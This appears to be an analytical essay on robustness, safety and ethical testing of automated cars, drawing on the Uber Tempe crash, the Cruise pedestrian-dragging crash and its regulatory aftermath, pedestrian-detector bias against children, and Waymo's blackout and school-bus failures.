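Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking of more than 7 m/s², or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check whether the danger was real and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the speed of impact. Uber designed it this way because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The designers of ACAS X and Auto GCAS faced the same trade-off between preventing collisions and avoiding false alarms.

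Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough. While braking builds up at a steady rate j, the speed lost after t seconds is

½ × j × t²

With j at 5 m/s³ and 1.2 seconds left, the car would have lost 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, and hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash Uber removed the delay and raised the limit on j to 20 m/s³. At that rate braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, so over the same 1.2 seconds the car would have lost about 16 mph and hit her at about 27 mph. The limit on j mattered more than the delay, and testers who looked only at the delay would have missed it.

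Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British car-testing centre, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle. An ordinary XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it, so the self-driving version was probably more dangerous in this situation than the car Volvo sold to the public.

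The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blames Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, with good reason. People who supervise a machine that seldom fails tend to stop paying attention, and this operator had completed the route 73 times. In autumn 2017 Uber had removed the second employee from each car so that it could run more cars. The company had also caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use in less than a year, although it seldom checked the videos.

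The protections also depended on each other. Uber's software held back from braking because the operator was supposed to act, so when she was distracted, neither braked.

### What each kind of test would have examined

To test robustness, engineers could have replayed a similar crossing with small changes, such as dimmer light, a different coat or shopping bags on the handlebars, and counted how often the output changed. Uber's software would probably have failed even without these changes, since its label for the pedestrian kept switching as the car approached. The predicted path is a better output to test for stability than the label, because the car brakes or steers according to the path.

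A safety test would have covered the whole car. Testers would send a dummy with a bicycle across a closed road at various speeds and angles, and the car would pass if it avoided the dummy, however its software classified it. The operator was part of the safety mechanism, so some runs would need an operator who looks away for five seconds.

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its operators regularly met them, and Uber trained the operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed the same way. Yet its software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 crashes and incidents in Uber's records involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of three, that record only shows that such a collision should happen less than about once in 17,000 trips. Forty cars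 each making ten trips a day would make that many trips in about six weeks.

An ethical test would have examined who carried the risk and whether that was acceptable. Suppressing the brakes spared people in and behind the car from needless hard stops, while increasing the risk to anyone in front of it. Removing the second employee let Uber test more cars but made the tests more dangerous for people on the street, who had not agreed to take part.

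A company that tests automated cars on public roads should have to justify the risk to people who cross in the wrong place, because some people foreseeably will, and Arizona law requires drivers to take care to avoid any pedestrian on the road. This includes the woman in this crash, even though she was crossing illegally with methamphetamine in her blood and the NTSB lists her impaired crossing as a contributing factor. Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of such tests before they began, so the state did not require Uber to justify the risk to anyone outside the company.

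### Passing one test and failing another

A car could label pedestrians correctly in rain, at dusk and from every angle, but leave all emergency braking to its operator. Its detector would pass a robustness test, but the car could still kill someone whenever the operator looked away.

Another car might stop whenever its software is uncertain. It passes the safety test because it never hits a dummy on the test track, but it fails a robustness test because it also stops for steam, shadows and plastic bags. It might also be unsafe on a public road, because drivers behind may not expect it to stop. In 25 of Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle rear-ended the test car.

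A car can also do well on average while putting one group at much greater risk. Suppose two detectors each meet 950 adults and 50 children:

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1%, or 9.5 people | 10%, or 5 people | 1.45% |
| Detector B | 2%, or 19 people | 2%, or 1 person | 2% |

Detector A misses fewer people overall than detector B but five times as many children. If a safety test only limits the average miss rate to 1.5%, A passes and B fails. If an ethical test forbids a large gap between groups, B passes and A fails. Neither test is enough to decide which detector to use. A developer could also close the gap by making A worse at detecting adults, which would help nobody. It is therefore better to set a maximum miss rate for every group than to limit only the gap.

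### Detectors that miss children

Real detectors have shown the same pattern. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested the 24 best methods on a standard benchmark and found that all of them missed children more often than adults.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight newer, publicly available detectors on 8,311 photographs taken from cars in Europe and the United States. Two people separately labelled the clearly visible pedestrians by age group and gender, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers counted a pedestrian as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped enough with the correct box.

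| Comparison | Average miss rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adults and children, all images | 23.8% and 43.9% | 20.1 points |
| Adults and children, by day | 18.8% and 41.3% | 22.5 points |
| Adults and children, at night | 37.7% and 63.2% | 25.5 points |
| Men and women, all images | 20.3% and 21.5% | 1.2 points |
| Men and women, at night | 33.2% and 36.6% | 3.4 points |

The overall age gap is smaller than either the daytime or the night-time gap. The miss rates imply that about a quarter of the adults, but only an eighth of the children, appeared in night images, where everyone is harder to detect. This raises the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's, so the separate day and night figures describe the problem better.

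Rain made the detectors worse for both groups and left the average age gap almost unchanged, at about 21 to 22 points. Li and colleagues note that three of the detectors no longer showed a statistically significant age gap in rain. This is probably because the rainy images included so few children. The children's miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20, too small to measure such a gap reliably.

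The results for skin tone are less clear. Across the eight detectors, the average difference was 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. Three detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. All the skin-tone data came from one American dataset, because the European ones contained too few dark-skinned people.

An early version of the same research reported the opposite, that detection was about 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people, and King's College London publicised it in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* gives the same numbers of images and labels for that version as the later paper does. The later paper's results replace the 7.5% figure. But *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites another study that found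 lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light, so whether skin tone affects detection remains open.

Children are probably harder to detect mainly because they are smaller. Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians detectors missed tended to take up less of the image, as children do. They also repeated the analysis with fewer adults and found much the same gap. This rules out the number of adults in the test images as an explanation, but the detectors may still have been trained on too few images of children.

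The effect of a pedestrian's size on safety is easy to estimate. Suppose a detector recognises a 1.7-metre adult at 60 metres. A 1.1-metre child looks equally tall at 60 × 1.1 / 1.7, or about 39 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, needs 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop with 7 m/s² of braking. It would stop 31 metres short of the adult but only 10 metres short of the child, a distance it covers in half a second at 45 mph. At 30 mph it would stop in about 13 metres, 26 metres short of the child. A developer can therefore reduce the danger to children by limiting the car's speed, without improving the detector.

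The gap is a safety problem because the car has less time to stop for a child. It is also an ethical problem because the extra risk falls on people who did not choose it and are often too young to judge traffic well.

A person's pose also affects how well detectors work. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on almost 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities, using marked body joints to work out each person's pose. The detectors did worse with people seen from the side, which is the usual view of someone crossing in front of a car. They also did worse with people whose legs were parallel, as when standing still, and with people whose lower bodies were partly hidden.

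Miss rates depended heavily on the minimum confidence the researchers required to count a detection. ALFNet missed 7% of people when they counted every detection, but 61% when they counted only detections with at least 75% confidence. Raising this threshold to avoid false alarms will therefore make a detector miss more people. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest biases, so a developer may not have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

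These figures don't measure the chance that a real car will hit someone, because the researchers tested detectors on photographs, whereas many self-driving cars also use radar or lidar and have many chances to detect each person. Repeated misses are not independent, since a child who is too small to detect in one image will be almost as small in the next. If they were independent, a detector that misses a child in 44% of images would miss the same child ten times in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. Testing the whole car with child-sized dummies would give much better evidence of the risk. The researcher Jie Zhang told King's College London that manufacturers' systems probably have the same biases because they are usually built on the same open-source systems. This is plausible, but manufacturers don't publish the details needed to check it.

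### Crash dilemmas and everyday risk

The best-known ethical debate about self-driving cars is over whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used an online survey to collect about 40 million such decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in many East Asian countries.

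Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had taken a different view in 2017, when its rules forbade any distinction by personal features such as age or sex in unavoidable accidents. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The survey results do not refute these rules, because a popular preference can still be unfair.

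A common objection is that such choices hardly ever occur. The car would need to know what will happen to each person and be able to choose between them, but be unable to stop. These conditions can be unrealistic. In Tempe, the software could not tell a woman from a vehicle, so it could not have compared her age with someone else's, and braking earlier would have avoided the dilemma.

Philosophers and engineers have replied that ordinary driving also distributes risk. Himmelreich made this case in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), and Goodall argued for treating the problem as risk management in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). For example, when a car overtakes a cyclist with a lorry oncoming, leaving the cyclist another half a metre might reduce the cyclist's risk of death from 3 to 1 in a billion but raise the passenger's from 1 to 2 in a billion. The total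 risk would fall from 4 to 3 in a billion, but the passenger's would double. The developer has to choose a distance even if no car in the fleet ever faces a crash dilemma.

This reply seems right, and it implies that testing everyday settings such as speed, distance and detection thresholds matters more than testing rare dilemmas. For example, the pedestrian detectors put children at a disadvantage without anyone having decided that they should, even though most survey respondents wanted to favour the young and the German commission wanted to ignore age.

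### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act deals with these questions in separate articles for "high-risk" AI systems:

- Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. This includes risks from foreseeable misuse, and the provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.
- Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers random errors as well as deliberate attacks, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness.
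- Article 27 requires certain users of these systems, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. They have to identify who could suffer harm and what they will do if it happens.

Article 9 covers safety and ethical questions in one process, and the backup plans in Article 15 are often safety mechanisms too. A provider that tests robustness separately can use the results to assess risks under Article 9. Article 27 adds the circumstances of a particular use, which the provider may not know.

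Under the Digital Omnibus changes, Articles 9 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 27 covers only listed uses, so it applies from 2 December 2027.

These requirements apply only indirectly to self-driving cars. Cars have their own EU approval rules, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. A European regulator therefore could not use Article 9 alone to make a car manufacturer measure how often its detector misses children.

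The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to support Article 9. Their draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), went out for comment in May, with publication planned for March 2027. It defines harm as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Interference counts even if the person suffers no loss or never finds out, as with secret surveillance. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can injure people, damage their health or interfere with their rights.

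This allows a provider to record unequal detection of children as both a risk of injury and a possible interference with their rights, but the two remain hard to compare. *AI Risk Management* tells providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels. It also treats some rights as absolute, so a low probability or a large benefit cannot justify violating them. Two providers could follow the standard and still reach different conclusions about the same detector.

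For a self-driving car, the three kinds of test compare as follows:

| | Robustness test | Safety test | Ethical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does performance hold when inputs or conditions change? | Does the car avoid endangering people, property and the environment under the defined conditions? | Who bears the risk, and is that acceptable? |
| Unit tested | Often one component, such as the pedestrian detector | The whole car, including its backup systems and any operator | The car, the people it affects and the company's decisions |
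| Pass criterion | Performance stays within a set margin | The car avoids collisions, or keeps their rate and severity below set limits | The car meets a stated norm, such as a maximum miss rate for every group |
| Typical blind spot | A detector that is consistently wrong, or a car that does not act on a correct detection | Hazards that nobody listed, and averages that hide a group at greater risk | Groups that nobody labelled, and risks that are equal but too high for everyone |

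## The 2023 Cruise crash: a safety manoeuvre that caused injury

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was one of its safety mechanisms, and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) filed two investigations of the crash with a California regulator. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators afterwards. Cruise paid for both and blacked out much of Exponent's analysis. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, says Exponent is known for working with defendants. The recorded times and speeds, and any findings that count against Cruise, are probably the most reliable parts of the investigations.

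### Seventeen seconds at a crosswalk

The empty taxi waited at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal and took 2.6 seconds to cross the taxi's lane. Meanwhile, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would clear its lane in time. She did, but oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane.

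| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | 17.9 mph | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The taxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The taxi's front bumper hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
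| 1.83 | Rises to 7.7 mph | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops again, with a rear wheel on her legs |

The software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with the two colliding. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, so the taxi did not slow down when the Nissan was about to hit her.

Exponent calculates that the taxi could still have avoided the pedestrian by braking the moment she landed in its lane. The software sent the braking command about half a second later, when the taxi had covered about 4.4 of the 6.6 metres between them. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

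However, that comparison leaves out the taxi's earlier driving. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that the taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was in front of it. A slower taxi would have had more time to react. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

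The first impact was therefore hard, though not impossible, to avoid. The taxi had already stopped, so it could easily have avoided the dragging by staying where it was.

### Why the software misread the collision

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, how severe the impact seemed and which side of the car was hit. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact it would only pull over into the outermost lane.

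The software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the taxi had been hit. By then the woman was so low and so close that the taxi's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and registered a side impact.

Even then, the taxi did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. With only one of these two errors, the taxi would probably have stayed still.

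In the Uber crash, the main problem was that the software kept changing its label for the pedestrian. In the Cruise crash, the changing labels made no difference to what happened after the impact, because the software treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle as a person. That was a sensible way to handle uncertainty about what the car had hit, but the software had no rule for when it was unsure where the person was.

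The taxi had other evidence that someone was underneath. The left front wheel had run over her and set off the anti-lock brakes, and a side camera showed her lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A protection against mechanical faults finally stopped the taxi. Her body held back the car, so one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction. Otherwise the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet.

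Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The map was wrong, but the software worked as designed, so it could have passed tests against its specification.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which Koopman explains is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering society SAE defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Despite the word "minimal", J3016 does not require the risk to be as low as possible.

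Cruise's cars had several ways to reach such a condition, depending on what they could still do. A car with degraded performance pulled over at the side of the road. One that had lost part of its main driving system slowed down while steering out of junctions and other dangerous places. One that had lost all of that system stopped in its lane. This order makes sense for a broken-down car, because the main danger comes from other traffic, but after a collision the main danger may be to a person the car has just hit.

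Stopping in a lane has its own risks. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, about a different defect, warns that unexpected braking can lead to a rear-end collision. A stationary car can also block an ambulance, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis in their way. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that these complaints may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly, although the investigators don't confirm it.

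The safest action depends on both the collision and the position of anyone on foot:

| What the software has registered | Where the person is | Safest action |
|---|---|---|
| Light contact with another vehicle | Nobody on foot is near the car | Pull over |
| Contact with another vehicle on a level crossing | Everyone is clear of the car | Drive off the crossing at once |
| A pedestrian hit at the side | In full view and clear of the car | Stay until a remote operator confirms this, then pull over |
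| A pedestrian hit at the side | Under the car | Stay and call emergency services |
| A pedestrian or unknown object hit at the front | Under the car or out of view | Stay and call emergency services |

After a side impact with a pedestrian, the software may not have located the person. Cruise's software pulled the taxi over without confirming that the woman was clear of it.

### Is pulling over the right default?

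In its recall filing after the crash, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise says that its cars pull over after a collision "in many cases". A defender of this default can argue that most collisions are minor, that hardly any leave a person under the car, and that a car stopped in traffic may cause a second crash.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 collisions, and in 10 of them a person ends up under the car, which would drag them if it pulled over. Suppose staying in the lane causes a serious second crash 1 time in 500. A third option is to pull over unless the car may have hit a person and cannot tell where that person is. Suppose this check keeps the car in place after 300 of the collisions, including 9 of the 10 with a person underneath.

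| Rule | People dragged | Serious second crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull over | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always stay | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Pull over unless a person may be missing | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Pulling over is the better of the two fixed rules, but adding the check prevents most of the remaining harm. The check doesn't have to be accurate to do this. In this example, 291 of its 300 stops are unnecessary, but together they cause fewer than one serious crash.

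The wait for remote help can also be short. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona were connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the software, which had requested their help, was already pulling the taxi over without waiting for an answer. Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote help after a collision, regardless of public pressure to clear the road. Designers still have to decide what the car does if nobody answers, for example because a power cut has stalled many robotaxis at once.

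### How to validate a post-crash fallback

In fault injection, engineers give a system false readings or disable parts of it, then check what it does. They could have tested Cruise's fallback this way by simulating a collision with a pedestrian and shifting her tracked position a little at a time.

Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide, so its side is 0.9 metres from its centreline, and the person lies 0.6 metres to the left of that line. If a tracking error shifts her estimated position just over 0.3 metres to the left, the system locates her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the car pulls over instead of staying where it is. An error of that size might not matter in ordinary driving, so a tester looking only at average tracking accuracy could easily miss the problem.

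Testers also need to combine faults. The taxi in San Francisco moved only because its system had both the side of impact and the map label wrong, so testing one fault at a time would probably have missed the danger. With 30 possible faults, there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, which a simulator can easily run. For the 4,060 sets of three, testers may have to choose the most plausible ones.

The injected errors should resemble those that a real crash would cause. Random errors shift the tracked position left and right, so software can average them out, but a blocked lidar can give the same wrong position repeatedly. The crash that triggers the fallback may also block or break the sensors that the fallback relies on, which is a common-cause failure. Engineers should therefore repeat the tests with a covered lidar, a broken camera, a wrong map and no connection to the remote assistants.

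Tests of collision avoidance usually end at the collision, because the system has then failed, so a post-crash fallback needs separate tests that begin after impact. On a closed track, engineers can put a dummy under the car, against a wheel or on the bonnet, and check whether the car stays still and whether the remote staff notice. Road driving cannot replace these tests. Cruise counted this crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, so its earlier driving had provided no evidence about what its cars did after injuring a pedestrian.

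Koopman proposes that such tests require the car to locate everyone near it, including anyone who may be underneath, before it moves at all. A monitor could enforce this, as in runtime assurance, by blocking any movement until all the sensors show that everyone is accounted for. Testers would also run the monitor through many harmless collisions to measure how often it needlessly keeps the car stopped in traffic.

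Cruise staff called the events of the crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but it is foreseeable that a car will sometimes knock a person into the next lane, and that a person hit by a car may end up underneath it. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts examine when each command would be unsafe. They could have found that pulling over is unsafe whenever someone is under the car, without having to imagine the Nissan knocking the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path.

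### What the recall changed

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise kept running driverless cars for another three weeks.

In November, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems, covering versions going back two years. Cruise had spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out when the problem could recur. It reported that the taxi would have stayed still on 2 October with the new software.

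As with Uber's simulation of its own crash, this shows that the engineers fixed the case they knew about. The filing doesn't explain how the new software decides where a person is, or what it does if the lidar view is blocked in some other way. The recall also covered only the response after a collision, not the late braking or the failure to predict that the Nissan would hit the woman.

### What Cruise told regulators

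Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At meetings with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, Cruise staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but did not mention that the taxi had moved again. Cruise also left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA.

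Omitting the dragging made the crash look like a hit-and-run by the Nissan's driver followed by hard braking from the taxi, which is how Cruise presented it to the press. The taxi alone caused the dragging. San Francisco officials, who saw the full video without interruptions, noticed that the taxi moved again after its first stop and asked about it.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but it had not interviewed any of them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

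California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise said this was partly because of what it had not disclosed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. The woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

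Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, before it had returned to driverless operation. There is therefore no record of how the new software handles collisions on public roads without a person at the wheel.

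## Waymo in a blackout and beside school buses: shared failures and fixes that must be proved

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. In December 2025, many of its cars stopped at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco, after they had all requested help from the same remote staff. That winter, its cars also kept passing stopped school buses after Waymo had updated their software to prevent this. Testing one car could not have revealed the first problem, and the second shows how hard it is to prove that a fix works.

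### How companies choose driving scenarios

The first list of scenarios comes from the operational design domain, the places and conditions a car is designed for. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 areas, so freeway scenarios mattered only there. A company can also narrow the domain when it finds a problem. Waymo's cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, so Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 as an interim remedy (NHTSA, 2026). But a weather limit only helps if the company knows where the water is, and in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

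Crash records show which driving situations injure people. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, which the company described in 2022, take their scenarios from human crashes, conflicts its own cars have encountered and suggestions from experts. Engineers stage or simulate a conflict, such as a car pulling out, and compare Waymo's response with that of a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road.

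Waymo made the same comparison after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

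This is a fair test of the car's reactions, but it takes its speed of 17 mph as given. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. Here it fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car that braked just as hard from the same spot at √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped before reaching her, so driving about 1 mph slower would have been enough. NHTSA (2026) records other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all reasons to slow down. Its investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools, as well as how they react.

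The standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example because a sensor or a rule is inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Engineers try to make known unsafe scenarios safe by changing the design, and they search for unknown unsafe ones. Waymo already knew about the scenario of one car at one dark traffic signal, and the car could usually handle it. A thousand cars in a city full of dark signals seems to have been an unknown unsafe scenario until December 2025.

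Engineers can use simulation to explore events that cars rarely encounter. In February 2026, Waymo announced a "world model", built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates artificial camera and lidar data for events its cars have almost never met, such as a tornado. Engineers still have to think of each event, and a realistic picture of a flood does not guarantee that the simulated car will slide as a real one would.

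The United Nations also uses a careful human driver as its standard. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways. The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a wider regulation for automated driving. Under the draft, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car is safe enough. The car must also pass track and road tests, and the manufacturer must report on its safety in use. The United States does not take part in the UN's approval system. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator NHTSA mostly steps in once a defect appears. Much of the public evidence about Waymo's failures therefore comes from recall filings.

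### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, and many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The company suspended service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, after tow-truck drivers had spent hours removing cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to get them off the road.

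Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then crosses in turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also request confirmation of its choice from remote staff, who give advice but don't steer the car. During the outage, the cars sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

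Waymo also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule for dark signals worked many times. But the company gives no figures for requests, waiting times or stuck cars. If 1% of attempts had failed, about 70 cars would have stalled, which could be enough to block a good part of a city centre.

Outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that the cars may instead have rejected the advice they got, or that Waymo may have had no good way to decide which requests to answer first. The order matters because pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and answering a blocked car achieves nothing until the one in front has moved. Waymo's later account confirms a backlog of requests but doesn't rule out these other causes.

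### Why a check that works for one car fails for a fleet

Suppose one remote assistant can answer μ requests a minute, and λ requests a minute arrive. If both the arrivals and the answering times vary at random, the average time from a request to its answer is

1 / (μ − λ)

as long as λ is smaller than μ. For an assistant who can answer two requests a minute, this gives:

| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer |
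|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 seconds |
| 1 | 1 minute |
| 1.8 | 5 minutes |
| 1.98 | 50 minutes |
| 2 or more | Grows without limit while requests keep coming at this rate |

The wait becomes long even before the assistant is overloaded, because the assistant has hardly any spare time to catch up after a burst of requests.

A fleet of 1,000 cars might have 20 such assistants, who can together answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute. The cars ask for unrelated reasons, so the number typically varies by only about four from one minute to the next. A manager looking at these records would conclude that 20 assistants were more than enough.

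In a blackout, each moving car might request help once every ten minutes. That is 100 requests a minute, and the staff can answer only 40, so the queue would grow by 60 a minute. If this continued for ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take 600 / 40 = 15 minutes to reach an assistant. After half an hour, it would take 45 minutes.

The queue would stop growing at about 600 cars, because waiting cars send no new requests and the other 400 send 40 a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. At any moment, 60% of the fleet would be standing still.

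In a test with one car, the same check would take about half a minute however often the testers repeated it. A blackout produces a common-cause failure, since one power cut makes all the cars need help at once. The power cut may also disable the phone network. Stalled cars become obstacles for other cars, which then request help too.

In the example, increasing the staff to 50 assistants would be just enough to answer 100 requests a minute, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day, and none of them could help if the phone network failed. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars more information about outages, so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". In the example, the overload disappears when each car sends less than one request every 25 minutes.

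However, Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so removing them could bring back whatever danger they prevented. If staff correct a dangerous decision in 1 request out of 500, dropping 5,000 requests would let through ten such decisions. Waymo could use its past requests to measure how often staff disagreed with the car's planned action. A low rate would be a good reason to drop the check, but the company has not published this figure.

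Designers also need to decide what a car does when it gets no answer. Smith has argued for years that there should be a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition" such a car is supposed to reach. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably less automated than its maker claims. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. In such a drill, testers could switch off the signals and the phone connection together, then count the blocked lanes after five, ten and thirty minutes. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said that "California loses power all the time", so the event was not an edge case.

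### School buses and an update that created a defect

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus but then drove around it, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation in October.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, describes a conflict between two aims. Waymo's cars are supposed to wait for school buses but also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

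The feature for priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers who tested only the new prediction method might have found it more accurate than the old one. To find the defect, they would have had to rerun the school-bus scenarios with the whole system, including those that earlier versions had passed.

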